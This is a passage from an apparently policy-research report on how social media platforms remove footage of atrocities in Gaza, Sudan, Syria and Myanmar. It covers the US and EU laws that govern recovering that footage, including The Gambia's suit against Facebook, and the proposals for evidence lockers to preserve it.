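For Gaza, most of the evidence comes from people who complained that a platform had treated them unfairly. Sada Social, a Palestinian digital rights group, recorded repeated cases of platforms removing posts or restricting accounts that had shared footage from Gaza. Global Voices' *Digital erasure* (2025) reports that Instagram accounted for 31% of the violations Sada Social recorded, TikTok for 27%, Facebook for 24% and X for 12%. These shares depend partly on where Palestinians post and which users know about Sada Social, so we cannot tell from them which platform removes the most.

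A larger study, *The Platformicide of Palestine* (Cristiano, 2026), analysed 3,520 cases from Facebook and Instagram between 2021 and 2025. Users had submitted the cases to 7amleh, the Palestinian digital rights organisation that published the study. Meta had removed content in 25% of the cases and suspended the whole account in 34%. Suspension hides everything on an account from other users. Activists, journalists and media outlets accounted for almost half of the suspensions.

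Cristiano could identify the rule that Meta had applied in only 1,144 of the cases. In 654 of those, Meta had applied its policy on dangerous organisations and individuals, as it did to the two Syrian users who shared statements from Hayat Tahrir al-Sham. Journalists were especially exposed to this policy, which accounted for 128 of their 180 cases with an identifiable rule. Some had reported neutrally on events involving a banned group, or quoted its public statements. After 7amleh took up users' complaints, Meta reversed its decision in 926 cases, about a quarter of the total, but explained the reversal in only 284 of them.

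The number of removals that Meta acknowledged as mistakes rose from 14 before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 to 248 afterwards. Cristiano concludes that moderation became less accurate during the war in Gaza. That is plausible, but Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes.

The study's main weakness, which Cristiano acknowledges, is that the cases are not a random sample. People submitted them because they believed Meta had wronged them, so the figures cannot show what share of Palestinian posts Meta removes. They are also weak support for the study's conclusion that the company is intentionally erasing Palestinians from its platforms. A complaint about a suspended account also does not show how much footage of the war was on it.

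### Removal because of sanctions

In October 2025 YouTube closed the channels of Al-Haq, the Al Mezan Center for Human Rights and the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights because of who ran the channels. A month earlier, the US government had imposed sanctions on the three Palestinian human rights organisations for helping the ICC to investigate Israeli nationals.

The Intercept (2025) counted more than 700 videos on the closed channels. They included an analysis of the killing of the Palestinian-American journalist Shireen Abu Akleh, testimony from Palestinians who described torture by Israeli forces, and a documentary about children killed on a beach by an Israeli strike. Copies of some survive on the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, Facebook or Vimeo, and videos that the groups made for other YouTube channels stayed up. No complete list of the missing videos is available, and many do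 not seem to be anywhere else online. The groups may still have their own files, but researchers cannot ask for a video if they do not know it existed.

YouTube also gave two different reasons for the closures. It cited a violation of its guidelines in its message to Al-Haq and gave the Palestinian Centre for Human Rights a similar explanation, but it confirmed to The Intercept that it had acted because of the sanctions. Anyone who later relies on the notices to the groups will mistake a sanctions decision for ordinary content moderation.

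It is disputed whether the law required YouTube to do this. A spokesperson said Google was committed to complying with sanctions and trade laws. Katherine Gallagher, a lawyer at the Center for Constitutional Rights in New York, argued that the statute behind the sanctions specifically exempts information, including documents and videos. Front Line Defenders' *OPT/Israel* (2026) notes that companies may cut ties with a sanctioned group out of fear or because of internal policies, even when the law appears to allow the relationship. The sanctions were still in place in October 2026.

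YouTube closed the channel of Addameer, a Palestinian prisoners' rights group, earlier in 2025. UK Lawyers for Israel, an advocacy group, had written to the company to point out that Addameer was under US sanctions.

Neither more accurate classifiers nor appeals about the videos' content would have saved any of these channels, because the channels were not closed for their content.

### Removal at a government's request

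A government can also ask a platform to enforce its own rules. Biddle (2026), in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show*, describes company records of Israeli requests to Meta during the war with Iran that began in 2026. Israel asked Meta to remove posts that mourned Iran's supreme leader or supported Iranian attacks, and some that showed Iranian missile impacts. Pictures of an impact could help investigators establish whether a missile hit a military target or people's homes.

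In some of the requests, Israel claimed only that the posts broke Meta's rules, not that they were illegal. Meta complied in some cases, but would not say how many of the Iran-related requests it had granted. It said that the requests were neither unusual nor improper, and that it assesses every report under the same policies, whoever sends it.

Removals that follow a government request are hard to study from outside, because Meta can record them as ordinary enforcement if it decides that the post breaks its rules. Without the request, Meta might never have examined the post. An investigator would need a record of the decision that also named whoever reported the post.

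### Sudan

In Sudan, fighters filmed many of their own crimes. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with the Sudanese army, captured El Fasher in October 2025 after a siege of more than eighteen months. Raymond's *Written Testimony* (2026) to a British parliamentary committee describes mass killing, rape and torture that RSF soldiers recorded and posted on social media. The UN's human rights office found that at least 6,000 people died in the first six days. Raymond, who directs the Humanitarian Research Lab at Yale, says the toll may be as high as 60,000.

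Investigators did save some of the footage. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Displacement, detentions, and killings following the RSF takeover of El Fasher* identifies at least six recordings in which an RSF commander known as Abu Lulu executes detainees and fires at bodies. The Independent reports that TikTok has since banned an account that carried his videos.

Journalists prompted at least one removal. Bellingcat worked out where several TikTok videos of an RSF child soldier were filmed, then asked the company about them. Dabanga's *Sudan's 'lion cubs'* reports that TikTok removed the child's account after that inquiry. By that time, one video had more than 1.6 million views. The removal is hard to object to because the account glorified the use of a child in war. The videos are also evidence of that crime, but Bellingcat had already examined them.

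Losses that nobody witnessed are harder to establish. Build Up's *Sudan's Digital Battleground*, a study of social media narratives about the war, found very little RSF content on Facebook and judged that Meta had most likely taken it down. This is an inference from missing content, and the RSF's preference for TikTok could also explain the absence. No organisation appears to have published a count of lost Sudanese footage, or an estimate of how much of it was removed by software without a request from anyone.

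### What surviving footage achieved

The Swedish case against Haisam Omar Sakhanh, a Syrian rebel who took part in the execution of seven captured soldiers, depended on more than the video the New York Times had published. Sakhanh denied acting unlawfully and claimed that the prisoners had been sentenced to death after a lengthy trial.

The prosecutor, Henrik Attorps, set out to show that there had been no time for one. He searched for Sakhanh's name on Google, found YouTube videos of him in the battle that preceded the executions, and obtained their exact upload times from YouTube. Facebook gave him data about an account of Sakhanh's armed group that was no longer online, including time-stamped announcements of the attack. He used these records to build a timeline showing that no more than 48 hours could have passed between the announcement and the killings. Al Jaloud and colleagues put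 the interval between capture and execution at 41 hours.

The execution video proved that Sakhanh was there, and the metadata disproved his defence. Some of that metadata came from an account the public could no longer see, so the case also shows how useful a company's retained records can be.

Al-Werfalli's first ICC warrant concerned the deaths of 33 people in seven incidents. In July 2018 the court issued a second, over the shooting of ten more people in Benghazi that January. His case was the first in which social media videos played a key role in starting an ICC investigation into a particular series of crimes. But al-Werfalli remained free until gunmen killed him in Benghazi in March 2021. The judges closed the case the following year, so the videos were never tested as evidence at trial.

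Footage can also matter outside a criminal court. The coalition's video of the air strike on Bassim Razzo's house became a key part of a New York Times Magazine investigation into more than 100 strikes, which showed that the coalition was killing civilians at a much higher rate than it claimed. In January 2017 the coalition began removing all its air strike videos from YouTube. The monitoring group Airwars had been saving Islamic State posts from bombed areas before platforms removed them. Its director, Chris Woods, told Human Rights Watch that the coalition once asked for a copy of an Islamic State video that had disappeared, which showed civilian harm from one of the coalition's own strikes.

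In Yemen, a video from April 2015 showed objects drifting down on parachutes and exploding in mid-air. Human Rights Watch matched the landscape to satellite images of the village of al-Shaaf, and the parachutes to an American cluster weapon, the CBU-105. US policy at the time barred the use of such weapons where civilians were known to live. Partly because of this evidence, the US government suspended new deliveries to Saudi Arabia in 2016, and the manufacturer soon announced that it would stop making the weapon. The video has since gone offline. If it had disappeared before researchers found it, they would have had a harder time proving that the weapon had landed in a populated area.

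### Has a prosecution failed because of a removal?

There appears to be no public record of a prosecution failing because a platform removed content. In the closest example, The Intercept judges that Attorps could well have failed to convict Sakhanh if YouTube had removed the battle videos, but YouTube had not removed them, and the court convicted him.

Removals may still have harmed justice. A prosecutor who never learns that a video existed cannot cite its loss as the reason for dropping a case, and an investigation that never begins produces no judgment to study. Julian Nicholls, an ICC trial lawyer who worked on the al-Werfalli case, said he lay awake worrying that a video he could have used might disappear before his team found it.

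Removal probably seldom decides a case on its own, because prosecutors usually have witnesses and documents too, and a video removed from YouTube may survive with a newspaper, an archive or the company itself. As a prosecutor, Attorps was worried about platforms removing such images, but as a citizen he was "a bit relieved", because the images can disturb the public and serve as propaganda.

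## Who can legally obtain removed content

Meta, Google and X are American companies, so a US statute from 1986 largely determines who can obtain the content they remove. Police in the United States can compel a company to hand over a removed video. Almost everyone else needs a government's help or the company's cooperation. No legal power can recover a copy that the company has already deleted.

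### What US law forbids companies to disclose

The Stored Communications Act (the U.S. Code chapter *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*) forbids a company that offers the public a communication service to "knowingly divulge to any person or entity" the contents of a communication it holds in electronic storage. "Contents" means what a user wrote, said or filmed.

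The act has looser rules for account records, such as a user's name or IP address. A company may not volunteer them to American authorities, but it can give them to others. Facebook acknowledged in a court filing that it could lawfully give such records to a foreign state. An investigator abroad may therefore find it easier to learn who ran an account than to read its private messages.

The ban on disclosing contents has several exceptions. A company may disclose a communication if the sender or a recipient consents. It may give contents to American authorities in an emergency that involves a danger of death or serious injury, and to a foreign government that has a special agreement with the United States. Another exception covers reports of child sexual abuse to a national clearing house. None is specifically for international courts, UN investigators, researchers or people bringing a lawsuit.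 Even when an exception applies, a company can refuse to disclose the contents.

For war footage, the act's consent exception matters most. American courts can treat a public post as the user's consent to disclosure, so the act is a weak reason for refusing to share a removed video that was once public. It is less clear whether the exception covers a video that software blocked during upload, because the uploader meant it to be public but nobody saw it. An investigator who can find the uploader could ask for explicit consent, but this is difficult if the uploader is dead or in prison, and an uploader who is the suspect would probably refuse.

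### What police can demand, and how quickly

The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out how American police can obtain user data from companies. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as a user's name, address, session times, IP address and means of payment. For other account records, police need a warrant or a court order, and a judge may issue the order only if "specific and articulable facts" suggest that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. For the contents of communications stored for 180 days or less, police need a warrant. The text allows weaker orders for older contents, but since a federal appeals court ruled against that practice in 2010, large companies have generally insisted on a warrant for all contents.

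Getting a warrant takes time, so the act also lets the authorities ask a company, without a judge's approval, to preserve records it already has. The company must keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the authorities renew the request. This stops a scheduled deletion but does not give the authorities the records.

The American Civil Liberties Union objects in *The Government Cannot Force E-mail Companies to Copy and Save Your Account* that investigators use these requests to make companies copy tens or hundreds of thousands of private accounts in case they become useful. It argues that the Constitution already allows police to seize evidence without a warrant if they have probable cause and the evidence is about to disappear. It also notes that investigators often take much longer than 90 days to return with a warrant.

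Only American authorities can make a binding preservation request. *18 USC 2711* defines "governmental entity" to include only federal, state and local bodies in the United States. Foreign police can ask American authorities to make the request for them, or ask the company to preserve the material voluntarily.

Foreign police usually have to use a mutual legal assistance treaty to obtain the contents. They send a request to their own justice ministry, which passes it to the US Department of Justice, which asks an American court for a warrant. A presidential review group estimated in 2013 that such requests took about ten months on average. A preservation request with one renewal lasts about six months, so the company could delete a video before the treaty request is completed.

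The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, created a faster route by letting police in countries that have an agreement under it send orders directly to American companies. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, but they cover only serious crime.

### How Facebook's Myanmar records reached the UN

Between August and December 2018, Facebook removed 490 pages, 163 accounts, 17 groups and 16 Instagram accounts in Myanmar, according to Human Rights Watch. Facebook also banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the commander-in-chief of the armed forces. The UN's investigators later analysed 43 of the removed pages for hate speech. Facebook announced that it had preserved the data.

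No preservation order had required Facebook to keep everything it removed. In September 2018 the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar recommended that all social media platforms "retain indefinitely" copies of what they removed, for use by courts and other credible bodies investigating abuses in the country, but the recommendation was not binding. In January 2020 the ICJ unanimously ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence while the genocide case was under way. The order was binding on Myanmar but not on Facebook, which was not a party to the case.

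The IIMM, the UN body collecting evidence on Myanmar, could not compel Facebook either, but Facebook kept some of the material at the IIMM's request. The company announced in August 2020 that it had handed over data, and by December 2021 it had made 13 deliveries totaling about 1.5 million pages, as the federal judge James Boasberg (2021) noted in *Application Pursuant to 28 U.S.C. 1782 et al v. Facebook, Inc*.

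These deliveries left out private messages between officers, which might have shown who planned the campaign. According to the law firm Sidley's summary of an earlier ruling in the same case, Facebook had given the IIMM only limited public postings because of how it interpreted the consent exception.

### The Gambia's suit against Facebook

The Gambia needed evidence that Myanmar had intended to destroy the Rohingya as a group. On 8 June 2020 it applied to a federal court in Washington under Section 1782, a US statute. The statute lets a court order a person or company in its district to produce evidence for "a foreign or international tribunal" if anyone with an interest in the case asks.

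The application covered public posts, private messages, documents from Facebook's own investigation of the network, and testimony from a company representative. Facebook called the request too broad. Opinio Juris' *The Republic of The Gambia v Facebook, Inc* (2020) argued that this was an exaggeration, since the request named 17 military personnel, four organisations and nine Facebook pages, along with the 20 individuals and organisations that Facebook itself had banned. The request also contained some broader categories.

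Facebook's main objection was the Stored Communications Act. Facebook (2020) argued that a civil subpoena could not override a criminal statute, and that The Gambia should use mutual legal assistance or a CLOUD Act agreement instead. Neither suited the case well. Mutual legal assistance is mainly for criminal investigations, but The Gambia was suing another state in a court that, as Facebook pointed out, has no jurisdiction over crimes by individuals. The Gambia also had no CLOUD Act agreement.

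The act's ban on disclosure covers communications in "electronic storage", so the outcome depended on whether the removed material fit that term. The term covers temporary storage and copies that a company keeps "for purposes of backup protection". Both sides accepted that the material was not in temporary storage, so the court had to decide whether a copy can be a backup when the company has removed the original. No court appears to have ruled on this before.

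On 22 September 2021, Magistrate Judge Zia Faruqui of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled mostly for The Gambia in *Republic of the Gambia v. Facebook, Inc.* (2021). According to Sidley's summary, Faruqui reasoned that Facebook's stored copies were not backups because Facebook had taken down the originals, leaving the copies as the only record. He also distinguished companies that carry people's messages, which the Stored Communications Act protects, from companies that moderate content. In his view, Facebook was moderating when it removed these accounts.

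Faruqui also found that the consent exception applied to the public posts, because the pages had reached almost 12 million followers and their owners wanted as large an audience as possible. He rejected Facebook's attempt to limit the search to posts from 2016 onwards because earlier posts, back to 2012, could help show how the genocide began. He also ordered the company to produce documents from its internal investigation, except legally privileged ones, but refused the request for testimony.

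In his conclusion, Faruqui compared Facebook to a surgeon who cuts out a tumour and sends it to a laboratory to identify the disease. He thought Facebook should likewise let others examine what it had removed. The Gambian government quoted this conclusion in a press release carried by The Point's *Gov't wins case against Facebook at U.S. District Court* (2021).

Facebook objected, and the case went to Boasberg, a district judge who could overrule the magistrate. On 3 December 2021 he ruled that Facebook could not disclose the private material.

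Boasberg first consulted dictionaries, which define a backup as a copy or reserve and do not require the original to survive. People usually make backups because they might lose the original. He then looked at why Facebook had kept the data. The company routinely stores removed content in case a user successfully appeals, and it had kept the Myanmar material partly in case a body such as the UN lawfully asked for it. Facebook's intention to keep the records available for investigators therefore helped bring them under a law that stopped it from giving them to The Gambia.

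Boasberg found further support in a 1986 congressional report, which discussed email that a user has read and deleted while the provider keeps a backup. Congress wanted to protect those copies. He saw little sense in protecting a message after the user deletes it but not after the company removes it.

Boasberg's most persuasive argument was that if removal ended a message's protection, as Faruqui's reading implied, a company could close anyone's account and then give their private messages to whomever it liked. He wrote that this would hand Facebook "the SCA-on/off switch".

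The Gambia asked Judge Boasberg to reconsider. It argued that foreign officials were not "users" under the act, and that people who broke Facebook's rules were not authorised users. He rejected both arguments in March 2022 in *Republic of the Gam. v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Boasberg, 2022), noting that the ban on disclosure does not mention users.

### What The Gambia obtained

By the time of a November 2021 hearing, Facebook had committed to giving The Gambia the public posts and their metadata, including those from pages it had removed. The Gambia did not get private pages or direct messages. Boasberg left aside the scope of the request and the question of testimony while the two sides negotiated, and he did not rule on Facebook's internal documents. There appears to be no public inventory of what the company delivered.

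This was still a significant gain, because the metadata could help show who had run the pages. But The Gambia needed about 17 months of litigation to get a commitment to hand over posts that had once been public.

### The case for protecting users from governments

Companies argue that strict disclosure rules protect users from hostile governments. Facebook told the court that the act protected "billions of global internet users" against violations of their privacy and freedom of expression. Mealey's (2021) reported that, after Faruqui's ruling, Facebook warned that his reading "renders meaningless the rights of billions of internet users".

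Section 1782 is also open to applicants who aren't trying to prove a genocide. For example, a military government could open a case against an exiled activist in its own courts, flood Facebook with complaints until the company suspends her account, and then apply to an American court for her private messages. Under Faruqui's interpretation, the Stored Communications Act would no longer protect those messages.

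The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge to Facebook* reports that Faruqui thought the narrow category of content at issue raised few privacy concerns, and that police could already reach private accounts with a warrant. An American court also has discretion to refuse a Section 1782 application, and would probably refuse one from the military government. But the activist's safety would then depend on an individual court's judgment, whereas a clear ban protects her in every case.

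The argument is strong for private messages but much weaker for posts that were public before the company removed them, because a hostile government could have copied those while they were online. Some danger remains, since upload locations and IP addresses could lead the government to someone who filmed its soldiers.

Boasberg's ruling seems right about the text of the act, but it leaves a state before the ICJ unable to compel an American company to produce private messages, however grave the case. Faruqui wrote that the act needed updating. Congress could create a narrow exception for international courts and require a judge to check each request, which would avoid exposing every suspended user.

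### European preservation and production orders

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content makes companies keep removed posts without waiting for a request. Article 6 requires them to preserve the content and related data for six months so that someone can challenge the removal or the authorities can investigate terrorist offences.

The duty covers only material that a company removes because of an official order, or under the special measures that the regulation imposes on services exposed to terrorist content. It does not cover a video that a platform removes under its own rules, which is how platforms usually remove content. The duty's purposes include terrorist offences but not war crimes as such. A soldier's film of himself shooting a prisoner may be evidence of a war crime without being terrorist content. An authority can extend the six months only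 for a dispute about the removal itself, so a prosecutor who needs more time for a criminal investigation must use another law.

Since 18 August 2026 that law has usually been the e-Evidence Regulation. It lets authorities in one EU country send orders directly to a company that offers services in the EU, even if the company stores the data elsewhere. Denmark does not take part. A preservation order stops the company from deleting data, and a production order makes it hand the data over, normally within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. A judge must approve production orders for content, which are available for crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, including war crimes.

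The regulation covers whatever a company has stored when the order arrives, including removed content that the company has not deleted.

| Law | What starts the duty to preserve | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| US Stored Communications Act | A request from an American authority | 90 days, plus 90 on renewal |
| EU regulation on terrorist content | Removal under the regulation | Six months |
| EU e-Evidence Regulation | An order from a judge or prosecutor in a criminal case | 60 days, plus 30 if needed, and longer once the authority has requested the data itself |

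All of these periods are short compared with the years an atrocity investigation can take. The e-Evidence Regulation is the most useful of the three for a European war crimes unit because the unit can use it to stop deletion within days and then obtain the data. A prosecutor in Sweden used upload times from YouTube to convict Haisam Omar Sakhanh, and a prosecutor in a similar position could now demand such records directly. But the prosecutor must already have a criminal case and know which account to ask about.

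American law may also prevent disclosure. If a company believes that a production order would force it to break the Stored Communications Act, it can object, and a court in the country that issued the order must decide whether to uphold the order. A European court could therefore require a company to hand over a video that American law forbids it to disclose. The consent exception should avoid most such conflicts for public posts.

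### The ICC and US sanctions

Only authorities in participating EU countries can issue e-Evidence orders, so the ICC cannot. But its founding treaty obliges its member states to help it gather evidence. Ireland, where Meta and Google have their European headquarters, is a member, so the court can ask the Irish authorities to use their own powers. A national prosecutor who has obtained a removed video for a domestic investigation may also be able to share it with the court.

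The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court (ICC), and a 2002 American law restricts cooperation with the court, with some exceptions. The ICC can ask a company to cooperate voluntarily, but the Stored Communications Act applies to whatever the company discloses in response.

The court can also accept material from anyone who has saved a copy, such as an archive or a witness. In May 2023 it launched an online portal for these submissions, OTPLink, as Peake describes. The portal doesn't help the court obtain videos that only a platform holds.

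US sanctions have made voluntary cooperation harder. In February 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order authorising sanctions on ICC officials, in response to the court's investigations of American and Israeli nationals. By the end of that year, the United States had sanctioned prosecutor Karim Khan, both of his deputies and eight judges. Americans and American companies may not provide funds, goods or services to a sanctioned person without permission.

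In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the ICC. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a European alternative.

It is uncertain whether giving evidence to the ICC would count as a service that the US sanctions forbid. In July 2025, a federal judge in Maine ruled that the sanctions probably violated the free speech of two American human rights advocates who worked with the ICC. The judge blocked the government from enforcing the sanctions only against those two, so a platform cannot rely on the ruling. There appears to be no publicly known case of a platform refusing an ICC request because of the sanctions, but such a refusal would probably stay private. YouTube closed the channels of three Palestinian groups after the US government sanctioned them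 for helping the ICC, so a cautious company could well decide that it is safer not to answer the prosecutor.

### Researchers and civil society

Independent groups have no power to demand removed content. In May 2020 Human Rights Watch sent Facebook, Twitter and Google the dead links from its own reports and asked whether it could regain access to the material for its archive. Companies have responded to similar requests from other groups by restoring the content or by saying that the law forbids them to share it. Human Rights Watch knew of no case in which a company had privately given a group content without also putting it back online.

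Facebook has agreed to give The Gambia removed public posts, which makes the legal explanation for withholding such posts look weaker. The Stored Communications Act alone does not explain a blanket refusal to share material that was once public. Other laws may still matter, particularly European data protection law, since a video of a massacre contains personal data about victims and bystanders.

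European researchers have a legal route through Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to internal data. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European base. If the regulator agrees, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes if it does not have the data or believes that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The system opened in October 2025.

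Researchers can use Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act to study removed content, including how often a classifier takes down war footage by mistake. Such studies could produce reliable loss rates. However, the law allows access only for research into systemic risks in the EU, so researchers could not use it to collect evidence for the ICC, such as a video of an execution. It also does not require platforms to keep removed content until a researcher applies. A separate provision gives researchers, including those at nonprofit organisations, access to publicly accessible platform data, which excludes removed posts.

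### Preserving a dead child's data

Britain has created a power to preserve data for investigations into children's deaths. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died in 2017 after viewing large amounts of content about suicide and self-harm. Her family spent years trying to obtain her data from social media companies, and the inquest did not conclude until 2022.

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from platforms on behalf of a coroner, the official who investigates unexplained deaths. That power helps little if a company has already deleted the account's history. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 therefore lets a coroner investigating a child's death have Ofcom order companies to preserve the child's data. Bereaved parents, including Ellen Roome, whose son Jools died in 2022, argued that an order could still come too late because someone first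 had to recognise that the data mattered. In February 2026 the government proposed making preservation automatic.

The power covers what the child saw and did online, so it could save posts that a platform later removes, as long as the company still has them when the order arrives. But a company might preserve a child's private messages as Ofcom requires and still argue that an American law, the Stored Communications Act, prevents it from showing them to the coroner. The agreement that lets British police send orders directly to American companies does not solve this problem, because it concerns serious crime and an inquest is not a criminal investigation.

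## Evidence lockers: proposals for storing removed content

An evidence locker is a restricted store for removed material that may be evidence of serious crimes. A platform could use one to take a video of an execution out of public view immediately while keeping it available for an investigator to request ten years later. Nobody appears to have built an international locker for atrocity footage, but the United States has a comparable system for images of child sexual abuse.

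### How the American system for child abuse material works

The system centres on the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private nonprofit organisation. If a reviewer at a video platform finds that a flagged file shows the abuse of a child, the company must report it to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible", according to the statute reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Reporting requirements of providers*. Human Rights Watch says the company must also take the video down and send NCMEC a copy, with the metadata and information about the user. NCMEC computes a hash of the file, shares the hash with other platforms so they can find more copies, and alerts the police in the United States or abroad.

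The company must also keep its own copy. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, this duty extends to other reasonably accessible files that may give context about the material or the person. These could include messages in which the user offered the video to others.

Until 2024 the company had to preserve all this for only 90 days. US Congress' *REPORT Act* (2024), which became law on 7 May, extended the period to one year, giving the police more time to get a warrant for the rest of the account. Human Rights Watch gives the old period as 90 days in one passage and 180 in another, but the words the Act replaces are "90 days". NCMEC can keep its own copy indefinitely, because federal law gives it a right to possess such images.

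A large platform that knowingly fails to report abuse can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for a later one, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A*. However, the law does not require companies to look for abuse, so a company that never scans its users' files and receives no complaints has nothing to report or preserve.

NCMEC also makes mistakes. A child protection worker told Human Rights Watch that it had sometimes added hashes of images that did not meet the definition of child sexual exploitation, and had wrongly notified the police. An innocent user could be put under surveillance as a result. A locker for war footage could do similar damage if its operators labelled a journalist's video as terrorist material and passed the journalist's name to the authorities.

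### Why war footage is harder

In most countries, possessing an image of child sexual abuse is a crime whatever the owner's reasons, so a platform that recognises such an image does not need to ask why someone posted it. Possessing footage of a killing is usually lawful, and the same footage can serve as propaganda, news or evidence.

A locker could avoid part of this problem by keeping both the propagandist's version and the documentarian's. But someone would still have to decide which violent videos are worth keeping. A clip of a destroyed apartment block may show a war crime or a lawful strike, depending on whether there was a military target, such as soldiers firing from the roof, and the clip alone may not show whether there was one.

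Majalla's *Big Tech Can Help Bring War Criminals to Justice*, a reprint of a Foreign Affairs article, suggests two ways to narrow the choice of what to store. Companies could use definitions from official bodies such as the UN human rights office, or concentrate on clear cases such as mass killings and chemical attacks. Software could find the clear cases more easily, but a locker limited to them would miss much of what prosecutors use, such as the Facebook photograph of a man posing beside a corpse that led a Dutch court to convict him of a war crime in 2019.

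There is also no obvious body to receive the material. NCMEC can pass its reports to the police because the police generally want to catch child abusers. In a war, the police may work for the government that committed the crime. If Facebook had sent the posts it removed in Myanmar to the national authorities, it would have given evidence to the suspects. The ICC and the UN's investigative mechanisms have limited mandates. American law restricting the disclosure of user content also has an exception for reports to NCMEC but not for reports to these international bodies.

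### Who should hold the material

*Digital Lockers*, which the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley published in 2021, compares possible models for an archive of atrocity evidence. Archives already exist for other criminal material, including terrorist content and evidence of antiquities trafficking. According to Majalla, these archives differ in who holds the content, who submits it, who can see it, and whether the law requires companies to preserve it.

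The simplest arrangement would be for platforms to keep removed content for longer. The metadata would stay attached to the video, and the company would not have to disclose anything until an investigator made a valid request. Some ICC judges prefer to receive evidence directly from the company, with a documented chain of custody from the uploader to the company to the court. But the evidence would depend on a private company's policies, which can change. The Blavatnik School of Government argues that technology companies should not be the custodians of such evidence and do not want to be.

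Human Rights Watch proposed an independent locker in 2020. Platforms would give it publicly posted material they removed as terrorist or violent extremist content, along with other posts that might be evidence of serious international crimes. The locker would include posts removed because their accounts were part of a coordinated deception, which was the reason Meta gave for removing most of the Myanmar military's pages. It would be nongovernmental and, unlike the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would have no duty to notify the police.

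Human Rights Watch compares the proposed evidence locker to a restricted research library. Police, international investigators, journalists, academics and human rights groups could apply for access, and the body running it would decide what each could see and on what terms. For example, an academic might get a set of videos without the uploaders' details, while a war crimes prosecutor might get both.

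Such a locker could hold videos that nobody outside the company had ever seen. A European war crimes officer told Human Rights Watch that when people watch a video before its removal, they usually mention it online, so he can ask the company for it. If software blocks the video at upload, he doesn't know what to ask for. With a locker, he could search for everything from a certain village in a certain week. Human Rights Watch left open how specific such requests would have to be. If they had to include the address of a particular post, the locker wouldn't help him find blocked videos.

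Tech Against Terrorism, a project launched by the UN Security Council, was already planning another archive, the Terrorist Content Analytics Platform, on which specialists would verify terrorist material from public sources. Its main purpose was to help small platforms find such material and to improve classifiers. It would also preserve some footage for researchers, but would not try to collect evidence of war crimes by regular armies.

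### Koenig's three archives

Alexa Koenig directed the Berkeley center when it published *Digital Lockers*. In May 2022 she told Thompson how her thinking had developed, in *Social media companies are facing pressure to start archiving war crimes evidence*. Campaigners had long wanted one big collection that everyone could use, but lawyers hated the idea because some of the information "could really get people killed".

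Koenig now saw a need for separate archives: a public one for history and memory, a secure one for legal evidence, and one for social scientists who study how platforms work and how people use them to spread propaganda. If a media centre uploaded an execution video with the prisoners' faces blurred, the public archive could show that version with the name of the village. The evidence archive could hold the uploader's details and, if someone supplied it, the unblurred original. Social scientists might need only the date, the classifier's score and the decision record, not the identities of the media centre's volunteers.

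She also suggested a practical way for companies to choose what to keep. Their software already flags graphic videos that break the rules. If a flagged video came from a specified place and period, such as Ukraine since February 2022, the company would move it to a repository and keep it longer, without first having to decide whether it showed a war crime.

The rule would work even if the company was a little slow to recognise a war. Suppose fighting breaks out on 1 March, and the company normally deletes removed videos after 90 days. If it adds the region to its list on 15 April, it still has every video it has removed since the fighting began and can keep them all for longer. If it waits until 1 July, it will already have deleted everything it removed in March.

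Even so, the company would need to know where a video came from, which is difficult if a refugee uploads it from another country. The rule also covers only what the software flags. A clip of a commander giving orders may contain no violence but be more useful to a prosecutor than another picture of the dead.

### White's standing mechanism

The UN has tended to create a new investigative body for each crisis, and each one must find money, hire staff and set up its computer systems before it can begin. *Closing cases with open-source* (White, 2023) proposes a permanent international body instead, with an evidence locker as a central part. Lindsay Freeman of the Berkeley center had also called for a permanent mechanism in 2022.

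At present, every investigative body has to make its own arrangements with each platform. White argues that a permanent mechanism could negotiate one set of agreements covering who may ask for content, what the platform will share, and how to protect privacy. This would be more convenient and might give investigators more bargaining power. The mechanism could also give everyone the same procedures for storing evidence, which national prosecutors could copy.

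White also argues that a shared locker would make trials fairer. Prosecutors usually have more money and staff than the defence. If defence lawyers could search the same collection, they might find a video that contradicted a witness or showed their client was somewhere else.

She concedes that the mechanism would have no more formal power over the platforms than existing bodies have. An agreement could commit a willing company to share material, but it could not override American legal protections against disclosure. The mechanism would need strong political support and would probably have to rely on voluntary contributions. States would also have to agree on which conflicts it should investigate.

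The table compares these designs with NCMEC and with archives that make their own copies.

| Design | Where the material comes from | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC | Companies, under a legal duty | Can receive files the public never saw | Works closely with one government's police |
| Longer retention by the platform | The platform's own removals | Metadata stays with the video | The platform can change its policy |
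| Human Rights Watch's independent locker | Companies | Open to journalists and researchers as well as courts | Companies may not be allowed to share everything |
| Terrorist Content Analytics Platform | Public sources | Specialists check the material | Not meant for war crimes evidence |
| White's standing mechanism | Investigators and, by agreement, companies | One set of procedures and agreements | Needs lasting political support |
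| Independent archives such as Mnemonic | Their own copies of public posts | Can start before any court does | Miss whatever platforms block at upload |

Only designs in which companies supply the material would help with footage that software blocks at upload. An international version would probably need a law, like the one NCMEC has, that requires companies to contribute material and permits them to disclose it.

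### The request from Congress in 2022

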